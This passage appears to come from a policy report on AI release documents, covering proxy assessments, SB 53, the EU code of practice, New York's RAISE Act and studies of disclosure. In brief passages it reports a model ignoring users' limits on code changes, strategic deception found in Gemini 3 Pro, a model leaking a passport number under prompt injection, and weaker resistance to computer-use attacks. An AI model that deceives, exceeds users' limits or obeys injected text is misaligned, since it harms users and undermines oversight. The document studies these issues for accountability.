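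A stronger model can also behave worse than a weaker one. OpenAI estimated that GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 Thinking on tasks from its own staff, although nearly all cases were low severity. For instance, GPT-5.5 more often ignored users' limits on what code it could change.

Google's use of the Gemini 3 Pro report for Gemini 3 Flash is therefore most convincing on questions such as whether the model could help someone build a weapon. The report is much weaker evidence about the strategic deception that outside testers found in Gemini 3 Pro, because the smaller model might be more or less prone to it.

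Safeguards need their own tests. The developer may train a smaller model to refuse differently, or run it with cheaper filters. If the developer also offers the smaller model to many more people, an assessment that relied partly on limited access to the stronger model would no longer fully apply.

Claude Opus 4.8 shows what can be missed when an assessment of an older model stands in for one of a new model. Anthropic disclosed in Opus 4.8's own system card that the model was less resistant to attacks during computer use, which an assessment of Mythos Preview could not have revealed. Anthropic published new results on Opus 4.8's behaviour and relied on the older model mainly for the argument about severe risk, where the proxy was strongest.

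A developer might reply that bad behaviour matters less in a weak model because the model can't do as much damage. This is often true of catastrophic harms, which would take a model considerable skill to cause, but less true of everyday ones. An assistant needs little skill to leak a user's passport number, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did in Google's prompt-injection tests.

This reason holds if quick tests confirm that the new model is weaker in each dangerous area and the developer reruns its tests of behaviour and safeguards. Automated tests would often be enough to confirm that the model is weaker.

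### What the public would learn about an invented model

Suppose a developer has published full safety results for its flagship model, which is below every capability threshold. The developer then fine-tunes a smaller model, Wren, for programming. Wren does worse than the flagship on most benchmarks, but it is better at hacking and easier to jailbreak. The developer offers Wren as a two-month preview before general release, with a Pro setting that makes several attempts at each problem.

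To predict what the public would learn about Wren, a reader can go through these questions in order:

1. Does the developer think that Wren needs a card? If not, results may appear later on a web page or come from outside testers.
2. Does the card come out with the preview? If not, people will use Wren for up to two months without it.
3. Which tests did the developer run on Wren itself? Only these can reveal that it is easier to jailbreak.
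4. Which conclusions rely on the flagship? If hacking is among them, the card will miss Wren's greater skill.
5. Did the developer test the Pro setting? If not, the published scores may understate what Wren can do.

The answers depend on the developer and the year. The table gives the likely outcome if each company did what it had done for similar releases.

| Practice | Document during the preview | Would the public learn that Wren is easier to jailbreak? | Would it learn that Wren is better at hacking? |
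|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI with GPT-4.1, 2025 | None | Yes, about a month after launch, from scores on a web page | No |
| OpenAI with the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models, 2026 | A preview card, an addendum or an update | Yes, from new scores | Perhaps, though the card might give only a verdict |
| Google with Gemini 2.5, 2025 | None at first, then a short card | Perhaps, in the family report | Probably not, because the conclusions on severe risk would be about the flagship |
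| Google with the Gemini Flash models, 2026 | A short card | Not clearly, because the card gives changes in policy violations but no jailbreak rate | Perhaps, if Google ran extra hacking tests |
| Anthropic with Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.8 | An addendum or a system card | Probably | Probably, from automated tests |
| xAI with Grok 4 and Grok 4.20 | A short card | Yes, if it included a jailbreak rate | Probably, for the ordinary setting |
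| DeepSeek with V4 | A technical report | Not from a safety section | Not from a safety section |

The Pro setting is the least likely to have its own results. OpenAI would generally use Wren's scores as proxies and would test Pro separately only if it expected a material difference. xAI left its multi-agent mode out of its dangerous-capability tests for Grok 4.20, so it might do the same here.

Wren's hacking ability is also easy to miss, because a developer that assumes the smaller model is weaker has little reason to check. Running one automated hacking test on both models and listing the scores side by side in the card would show that the assumption was wrong.

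## What laws and codes require a release document to contain

When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card in April 2025, no American law required it to publish one. California has required a release document for the largest models since January 2026, and New York will require one from January 2027. EU law requires several documents, but the public sees fewer of them than regulators and business customers do. Under all these rules, a developer's duties depend mainly on the model, how much it has changed and, in the two states, the developer's revenue, rather than on the document's title.

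### California's transparency report

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained or begun training a frontier model. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore become a frontier model if an update used 2 × 10²⁵ more, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶.

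The definition is based on computation, so a developer can't exempt a model by pointing to a more capable one in its own range, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1. But outsiders can rarely tell which models qualify, because developers seldom publish how much computation they used. Small models are especially hard to classify because the definition doesn't mention distillation. A distilled model may fall below the threshold even if the larger model it was distilled from is far above it. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, and it must consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

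A frontier developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The basic report could fit on half a page and has seven items: the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

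Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also summarise four things:

- their assessments of catastrophic risk under their own safety framework
- the results of those assessments
- how far outside evaluators were involved
- what else they did to follow the framework

The lighter report for smaller companies was one of several changes that narrowed the bill, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

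A catastrophic risk here is a material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. This threshold is far lower than the one in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, but it still excludes everyday harms, so a developer can comply without publishing a jailbreak rate or any result on how its model answers people in distress.

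The law lets a developer publish the required information "as part of a larger document, including a system card or model card", so a nine-page Google card and a 200-page Anthropic card can both qualify if they contain it. The California Legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" in its findings, but the law sets no template, required tests or minimum length for a summary. A one-sentence statement that a model is below every threshold might count as a summary of the results.

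SB 53 is stricter about timing and has no exception for previews, because "deploy" includes making a model available to any third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. If the law had applied in March 2025 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had been above the computation threshold, Google would probably have had to publish a report on the first day of the public preview.

Developers may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security or public safety. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full text for five years.

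### What "substantially modified" leaves open

Most releases from the leading developers in 2026 have been updates or variants of existing models, so whether they require a new report depends on which changes count as substantial. The California Legislature didn't define the term, but each large developer must explain in its safety framework how it determines when a model has changed enough to require a new report. Smaller frontier developers don't have to publish a framework, so no written test applies to them.

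This arrangement has some advantages. A fixed test, such as a 10 percent increase in training computation, would miss a change that took little computation but made a model much better at hacking, and would catch one that took a lot but only improved its French. Developers also know their models better than legislators do. But the rule is vague, so the company that has to write the report has a lot of freedom to decide when one is due.

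OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company uses to comply with SB 53 and the EU code, describes when OpenAI will update its report on a model subject to EU law, for instance after further training that materially changes the model's abilities. It also says that OpenAI may run lighter tests when it releases an updated model, to decide whether the EU report needs an update or the model needs more safeguards. The framework doesn't use the term "substantially modified" or give a separate criterion for California. OpenAI could argue that the lighter tests serve this purpose, but a reader still can't use the framework to predict whether the next point release will get a transparency report.

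Anthropic has used similar wording in its own proposal for transparency rules, under which developers would update system cards "if models are substantially modified".

The word "new" is also undefined. GPT-5.1 might count as a new model or as a modified GPT-5, and if it is new, its developer must issue a report however small the change. A developer can argue that a "Pro" setting needs no report, because using more computation per question doesn't modify the model.

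### Penalties and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A large developer that fails to publish a compliant report can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Large developers are defined as having annual revenue above $500 million, so one penalty is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, and bad publicity may deter them more. Smaller frontier developers must also publish the basic report, but the penalty doesn't apply to them.

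Only California's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. A large developer that publishes its card on time can still be liable if it breaks its own framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

In February 2026, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). The model had raised concerns about hacking, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the company's first to reach the High level in cybersecurity. OpenAI had published a system card for the model, so the dispute wasn't over a missing document. The company disputed the claim and said it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53".

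### Four documents under EU law

The EU's AI Act covers all providers of general-purpose AI models and has extra rules for those whose models pose "systemic risk". This is a risk that comes from abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and that could have a large effect on the EU market. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that a model has such abilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

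A developer can sign a voluntary code of practice to help show that it complies, but the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) states that following the code isn't conclusive proof of compliance. The Commission expects this chapter to be relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models, while the chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers.

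The Act and the code together produce four documents that are easy to confuse.

| Document | Which models | Who can read it | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model documentation, for which the code has a form | General-purpose models, with an exception in the Act | The AI Office on request, and companies that build on the model | Technical information about the model |
| Safety and Security Model Report | Models with systemic risk | The AI Office | Evidence on severe risks and the reasons for release |
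| Summary of the Model Report | Some models with systemic risk | The public | High-level results and safeguards |
| Summary of training content | General-purpose models | The public | Sources and processing of training data |

The European Commission's AI Office oversees these models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies building on a model should normally get its documentation within 14 days, and developers must keep the documentation for at least ten years. The code recommends publishing it but doesn't require this.

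The Model Report is the closest of the four to a full system card, and in some ways it must contain more. The developer must justify its conclusion that the risks are acceptable, describe how it made the decision, and state the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate the justification. Many public cards lack this last item, so readers often can't tell what result would have stopped a release.

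The report must also include all test results relevant to systemic risk, explain how the developer ran and scored each test, and provide at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each one. With these samples, a regulator can see whether the model solved a hacking challenge through real skill or an unintended shortcut. The developer must also outline its plans for developing the model over the next six months and report changes that affect oversight, such as the model's reasoning becoming harder for people to read.

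The European Commission's code requires developers to give the AI Office access to the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, with no redactions except those required by national security law. If the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, the full report can be up to 15 business days late, but the developer must immediately provide an interim version with its reasons for releasing the model. A developer may send a public link instead of a confidential file, so a published report could serve as the Model Report.

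The public is entitled to much less. Developers must publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and they can remove commercially sensitive information. It is hard to say in advance when publication will be necessary, and the developer makes the initial judgement.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework treats the EU Model Report and California's transparency report as one document, even though the EU report can be confidential and California's must be public. OpenAI also says it publishes details of its assessments in system cards or other reports at launch, so it probably uses the system card to meet California's requirement.

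### The training summary for GPT-5.6 Luna

The summary of training content is separate from all of this and covers data rather than risk. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.6 Luna* (2026) examines OpenAI's summary for Luna. The summary follows the official template, with sections on public datasets, private datasets, material collected from the web, user data and synthetic data. The lab gave it 67.76 percent for transparency and 47.52 percent for usefulness, mainly because OpenAI gave general descriptions where the template encourages more detail.

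OpenAI linked to the training data summary for GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model, from one of its help pages. The lab also reported that no equivalent summary seemed to be available for Sol or Terra, the two more expensive models, one of which is the flagship. It checked on 4 August 2026, almost four weeks after their general release. This doesn't prove a violation, because OpenAI may have published summaries somewhere the lab didn't look, or added them since.

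### Updates and "similarly safe" models

The EU code has clearer rules on updates than SB 53. Signatories must update the Model Report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their case for release. Examples include a serious incident, a new use, or a material change in the model's abilities, tendencies or access to tools. The code also covers increases in computation at the time of use, so a Pro setting that uses more computation can require an update even if the underlying model is the same. If a developer deliberately makes a change that requires an update, it must finish the new assessment and the updated report before releasing the changed version.

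Each update needs a version number, a date and a change log explaining what changed and why. The developer must give the AI Office access within five business days of approving the update.

For its most capable models, a developer must also send an updated report at least every six months. It can skip this if the model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed, if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. OpenAI's framework states the first exception more loosely, requiring only that the model's capabilities have not "materially changed". Under that wording, OpenAI could skip the six-month update for a model that had become easier to manipulate but no more capable, though the general rule on material changes might still require an update.

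The code's "similarly safe" category reflects the argument that a stronger model already has an assessment. The developer compares its model with a safe reference model separately for each systemic risk. The reference model must either have gone on the market before the code was published in July 2025 or have been through a full assessment, with a Model Report sent to the AI Office. The developer must also know enough about the reference model and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

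The new model then has to pass three checks:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant light benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin or minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
3. The developer knows of no other difference, including in the model's tendencies or safeguards, that could materially increase the risk.

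These checks address two weaknesses in developers' use of proxy results. The benchmarks must be relevant to the particular risk, so a lower score on general tests isn't enough. The comparison also includes tendencies and safeguards, so a less capable model doesn't qualify if being easier to jailbreak makes it materially riskier. The requirement to fully assess the reference model should also limit gradual drift, though the exception for older models weakens that requirement.

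A developer whose model qualifies doesn't have to get independent outside tests for that risk or publish a summary of the Model Report. It must still explain in the report why the model qualifies, but that explanation goes to the AI Office. A reader who sees no public summary therefore can't tell whether the model qualified or the developer thought publication unnecessary.

### New York from January 2027

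New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment brought the law closer to California's. The law now identifies large developers by revenue instead of computation, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains.

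New York's RAISE Act, like California's law, sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ operations and requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The act doesn't cover companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The wording of its reporting duty, as given in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, is almost the same as California's. A developer that already meets California's rule can probably use much the same document in both states.

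The main difference is that a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can, as IRMI notes, adopt rules to implement the law. Its rules could define a substantial modification or specify how detailed a summary must be. Since developers rarely write a separate card for one state, a New York rule could change the card that everyone reads.

New York's RAISE Act will require developers to file disclosures with the state as well as publish documents, according to Davis Polk. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* lists charges on large developers to pay for oversight and a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, compared with California's usual 15 days. Lawmakers dropped third-party audits from the final version, so the developer's own account will remain the main evidence in its report.

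### One point release under three sets of rules

Suppose a large developer has published a full system card for Finch 2, a model that took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train. The developer has signed the EU code and sells the model in California, New York and the EU. Two months later, it trains Finch 2 for another 2 × 10²⁴ operations, less than 1 percent of the original total, to produce Finch 2.1, which is better at programming. The new version solves 35 percent of a set of hacking challenges, up from 20 percent. Its biology scores are unchanged, and its answers to users who mention self-harm are slightly worse.

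If no law or code required more, the developer would publish a four-page addendum with scores on everyday harms and one sentence saying that its earlier conclusions about severe risks still hold.

| Rules | Does Finch 2.1 need a new report? | What the public gets | What the regulator gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Yes, if it is a new model or the developer's framework treats the change as substantial | Seven basic facts and summaries of the severe-risk assessments | No separate copy of the transparency report |
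| EU code | Yes, if the gain in hacking materially undermines the earlier case for release | A summary, if necessary for dealing with the risk | An updated Model Report with the new results |
| New York, from 2027 | Probably as in California, unless the new office adopts a stricter rule | A similar transparency report | Separate filings |

If California's rule applies, the developer can keep the addendum format but will have to add to it. The single sentence on severe risks might pass as a summary of the results, but the addendum would also need to state the release date and the other basic facts, how far outside evaluators were involved, and what else the developer did to follow its framework. SB 53 doesn't make clear whether the addendum can refer to the original card for facts that haven't changed, so repeating them would be safer. If the developer decides that the change isn't substantial,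 it doesn't have to publish a report.

Under the EU code, the rise from 20 to 35 percent would probably keep Finch 2.1 from counting as similarly safe on cyberattacks, though it might still qualify on biological weapons. The developer would then need a new assessment of cyberattacks before release, normally with independent testers. It would give the AI Office the hacking scores, sample attempts and the revised argument for release, but might publish only a paragraph. The developer would also have to update the technical documentation, and probably the training summary if it had used new data.

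If Finch 2.1 had a hacking score of 20.5 percent instead, it might count as similarly safe on every risk. The developer could then skip the outside tests and the public summary, and would only have to explain its reasoning to the AI Office.

The decline on self-harm would get the least attention. It isn't a catastrophic risk under SB 53, and New York's rule is unlikely to cover it either. Developers following the EU code must consider public mental health when identifying systemic risks, so a large enough decline could appear in the Model Report, but a slight one probably wouldn't. The developer could therefore remove the self-harm scores from its addendum and still meet all three sets of reporting rules.

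## Studies that measure what the documents contain

The law mostly lets developers choose which kind of document to publish, so it matters whether that choice affects how much readers learn about safety. Comparing a system card with a model card doesn't answer this, because the two usually come from different companies. Anthropic writes system cards, Google writes model cards and DeepSeek writes technical reports. If Anthropic's documents contain more safety results than Google's, the format might be the reason, or Anthropic might publish just as much under any title.

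Suppose a researcher checks documents against a list of 40 safety items. Developer A publishes only system cards, which cover 30 items on average, and developer B publishes only model cards, which cover 12. The 18-item gap could come from the format, the developer or both, and collecting more of the same documents won't show how much each contributes. A system card from B for a similar model would help separate the two effects. If it covers 14 items, the format explains about 2 of the 18 and the developer about 16. If it covers 28, those figures are reversed.

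What a document contains also depends on the model, since a developer has more to report about a model that might help with a cyberattack than about one that plainly can't. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measure what release documents contain, but none compares different kinds of document from the same developer about the same model.

### One document from each developer

In 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared how seven developers reported on dangerous capabilities. It chose one model from each developer and counted the pages.

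| Model | Document | Total pages | Pages on severe risks | Pages on other safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, with Sonnet 4 | System card | 122 | 36 | 10.5, plus 29 on alignment |
| OpenAI's o3, with o4-mini | System card | 31.5 | 16 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Model card | 17 | 8 | 2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Model card | 14.5 | 1 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Technical report | 22 | None | None |
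| GLM-4, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI | Technical report | 12.5 | None | 1 |
| xAI's Grok 3 | No card | – | None | None |

Both system cards have more on severe risks than either model card, and the technical reports have nothing. The format may explain this difference, but with only one document per developer, it could also be that Anthropic and OpenAI disclose more than the others.

Differences within a format are more informative. Google and Meta both published model cards of about 15 pages, but Google's had eight pages on severe risks and Meta's had one. The institute found detailed numerical results on cyberattacks in Google's card and no numbers on them in Meta's. Severe risks took up nearly half of Google's card, about the same share as in OpenAI's system card. The first version of Google's card, from April 2025, had six pages, while the version the institute counted had 17 pages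 under the same title.

The institute also listed material outside the main document, which makes some developers look more open than their cards alone would. It included a separate 45-page paper on stealth and situational awareness for Gemini 2.5 Pro, more than twice as long as the card itself, a 25-page report on safeguards for Claude Opus 4, and the Safety Evaluations Hub for OpenAI. Including this material is reasonable when judging a company, but anyone studying what model cards contain would have to leave it out.

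### Scores that depend on what counts as evidence

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the best-known measure of openness in the industry, has the same difficulty on a larger scale. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. The average was 40.69. IBM scored 95, and xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each. Only ten of the indicators cover the model's risks and the measures against them, while 34 cover what went into the model, such as data, computing power and labour, so the totals aren't safety scores.

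The Index scores companies using evidence that goes well beyond their release documents. The team asked each company to submit a report on its own practices. Seven did, and the team itself gathered the evidence for the other six (Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI). Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher. Some of that gap probably reflects a greater willingness to disclose, but a company can also use its submission to publish facts that were never in a model card or system card. In the 2024 edition, companies did this for an average of 16.6 indicators each.

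The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but the change is hard to interpret because the team also rewrote the indicators and added new companies. Mistral submitted a report in 2024 but not in 2025, and its score fell by 37 points. Missing submissions can't explain every decline, because Meta submitted a report both years and still lost 29 points.

Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives the evidence behind each of OpenAI's scores for o3 and o4-mini. On the first 28 indicators, which cover data and most of the questions about computing power, OpenAI earned one point, for naming its web crawler and explaining how websites can opt out. That information came from an article on OpenAI's approach to frontier risk, so OpenAI would have scored zero on all 28 if only the system card had counted as evidence. The system card has a section on training data, but its general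 statements, such as one about "rigorous filtering", earned no points.

Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) rely only on public information in *AI Transparency Atlas*, published the same month as the Index. They first read the documents for five frontier models (Gemini 3, Grok 4.1, Llama 4, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5) and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, and found 947 different section names. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them, evaluation under 52 and training under 38. Because the names vary so much, finding the same item in two cards takes work. Over 90 percent of the Hugging Face cards described the model's architecture, but only about 65 percent mentioned safety evaluation, often superficially.

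They then scored 50 models automatically. For each item on their list, such as jailbreaks or child safety, a program searched the web for model cards, system cards, technical reports, blog posts and code repositories. Three language models used the results to label the item as detailed, mentioned or absent, and the majority label determined the score. The whole exercise cost less than $3. The largest losses were on deceptive behaviour, where the models lost 148 of a possible 200 points (four per model), or 74 percent.

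Because the program pools everything it finds about a model, its scores can't show whether one kind of document contains more than another. If a jailbreak rate appears only in a system card and the intended uses only in a blog post, the model gets credit for both. The program may also mark a published result as absent because its search missed it. Mamirov and colleagues don't report comparing the program's scores with those of human scorers. They describe their list as having 23 items, but the published version has 36.

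xAI scored about 80 percent in the Atlas and 14 out of 100 in the Index. The Atlas gives 45 percent of its weight to safety tests and severe risks, which take up most of xAI's short cards, while the Index gives much more weight to data and computing power, to which xAI's Grok 4 card devotes one paragraph. Both scores may be fair answers to different questions. They would still lead a reader to opposite conclusions about whether short model cards are informative.

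### Many cards of the same kind

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, looked at the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face in January 2026. All but two had a model card of some sort, and 376 had fields about safety. The researchers counted safety-related words, using categories from a US government guide to AI risks.

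Cards from Meta and Google had many such words and those for Alibaba's Qwen models had few. When the researchers grouped cards by the similarity of their text, cards from the same developer tended to fall together. Popularity, in contrast, explained almost nothing. They measured this with R-squared, which compares two sets of prediction errors:

R² = 1 − (squared errors when using downloads to predict the word count) ÷ (squared errors when always guessing the average).

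A value of 1 would mean that downloads predict the word count perfectly, and 0 would mean that they don't help. Chae and colleagues got less than 0.01, so knowing how often people download a model reduces the squared error in predicting the word count by less than 1 percent. But all 500 models are popular, so the result doesn't show whether popular models have better cards than obscure ones.

The evidence about developers is less exact because it comes from charts and clusters, with no R-squared for developer to compare with the one for popularity. Many of the 500 models also belong to the same families, and 96 are Qwen models. If a developer reuses one card's text across a family, one wording decision can look like dozens of separate observations.

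Word counts are also a poor measure of safety content. The list includes "capabilities" under both information security and weapons, which may be why these were the two most common categories. A card that advertises a model's "reasoning capabilities" would count towards both. "Synthetic", which usually describes training data, counts towards abusive content. A vague warning that a model "may produce violent, hateful or illegal content" contains three of the listed terms, while a far more useful sentence reporting that the model refused 98 percent of 2,000 requests for bomb-making instructions contains none.

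Despite these weaknesses, the study is good evidence that calling a document a model card doesn't determine what it contains. It can't show whether the same developers would have disclosed more in a system card, because nearly every document in the sample is a model card.

A smaller audit avoids the problem with word counts by looking for particular tests. In *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) checked the public documents of 14 popular image and video generators for tests related to child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Five generators, including Midjourney and xAI's Grok Imagine, had no card. Of the nine cards available, only those for OpenAI's Sora and Sora 2 included child-safety tests. OpenAI's card for DALL·E 3 reported tests on explicit content but not on children or CSAM. The other six, including Google's cards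 for Imagen 4 and Veo 3.1, reported no tests on any of these subjects.

Having a card is therefore a weak sign that a developer has published this kind of result. The developer seems to matter, since both exceptions come from OpenAI, but the DALL·E 3 system card is also from OpenAI and is not an exception. It dates from 2023, and OpenAI's practice may have changed before Sora. Kale and colleagues caution that a missing test doesn't imply missing safeguards. US law bars developers from deliberately generating such material, so some test a substitute or avoid the subject. Changing the format of the documents would not remove that restriction.

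### A study that allows for the developer

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, come closest to the right method. They collected 186 reports that developers published with their models, including technical reports, model cards, system cards and blog posts. They rated each report from 0 to 3 on seven topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance between groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs, and the labour behind data and moderation. A vague mention scored 1, a concrete result 2, and a result with enough detail to interpret it 3.

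The average scores don't follow the pattern in the Future of Life Institute's page counts.

| Developer | Sensitive content | Bias | Environmental costs | Financial costs | Average of all seven topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.13 | 0.67 | 1.30 |
| Meta | 1.75 | 1.5 | 2.75 | 1.0 | 1.18 |
| DeepSeek | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.77 |
| OpenAI | 1.29 | 1.47 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.74 |
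| Anthropic | 1.33 | 1.22 | 0.0 | 0.22 | 0.51 |

DeepSeek ranks above Anthropic, which published a 122-page card, even though DeepSeek's R1 report had no safety tests by the institute's count. The seven topics exclude severe risks such as biological weapons, which take up much of Anthropic's card, and include training costs, which suit a technical report. Whether one format contains more safety information therefore depends on what the researcher counts as safety.

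Reuel and colleagues analysed the scores with a regression that gives each developer its own baseline. This lets them, for example, separate changes in reporting over time from differences between developers. They mainly examined the openness of the weights, the type of organisation and the year. Their main results include no estimate for the kind of document, but they have released their data, so another researcher could label each report by kind and rerun the analysis.

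They also interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. The interviews suggest that incentives matter at least as much as format. Reporting on bias and the environment had declined. Meta had switched from a paper to a card for its most recent release, which had only vague statements about bias. One interviewee said their company played down bias because of the political climate. Another said companies left out environmental figures to avoid looking bad. A company with those concerns could leave the same results out of a longer document.

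### What would isolate the effect

The best comparison would be between two different kinds of document that one developer published for two similar models. Several pairs of releases nearly meet these conditions, but each has a complication.

| Pair of documents | What stays the same | What still differs |
|---|---|---|
| System card for GPT-4.5 and no card for GPT-4.1, 2025 | The developer, roughly the date, and OpenAI's view that neither was a frontier model | The models' abilities and uses |
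| Model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | The developer and, roughly, the model | Two more months of testing |
| Model card and framework report for Gemini 3 Pro, 2025 | The developer, the model and the month | Google wrote the two to be read together |
| System card for GPT-6 Astra and addendum for GPT-Rosalind-6, 2026 | The developer and the model's weights | Who can use the model and what it refuses |

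A few dozen pairs might settle the question, though a single pair would not. A researcher would score each document twice against a fixed list, first alone and then with the documents it refers to. The list would treat new results, proxy results and cross-references as separate answers, because otherwise an addendum that repeats an old verdict would look as informative as one with new tests. Ideally, the scorers would not know the developer or the title.

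The analysis could then use the equation

score = developer + kind of document + model's ability + date + error.

A regression with a separate term for each developer estimates the difference between kinds of document only from companies that have used more than one kind. This removes differences between developers, such as Anthropic and DeepSeek, but it leaves few companies to compare, and many of the comparisons would come from OpenAI and Google.

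*Silent Revision* (2026) studies developers' safety frameworks in this way, comparing successive versions of each company's framework with the company's own account of what changed. OpenAI's account of one revision is 1,971 words long but identifies only 18 of 42 material changes. Across the study's 12 pairs of versions, the share of changes that weakened a framework stays between 67 and 78 percent when each company is left out in turn, so no single company is responsible for the result. A study of release documents would need the same check, because one unusual company could easily make format appear to have an effect.

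Such a study would also have to account for developers choosing the format. If OpenAI writes an addendum because a model has barely changed, the addendum may be thin because OpenAI ran few new tests. Outsiders can't tell whether a developer left out a test or never ran it. The EU's AI Office is in a better position, since a Model Report must include every test result relevant to systemic risk. It could compare those reports with the public documents to see whether developers leave out more of their results when they publish a short card.

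Nobody appears to have published a study of release documents with this design. Existing work supports only the narrower conclusion that documents of the same kind can differ greatly in their safety content. No one has yet measured how much a given developer would disclose about the same model in a different format.
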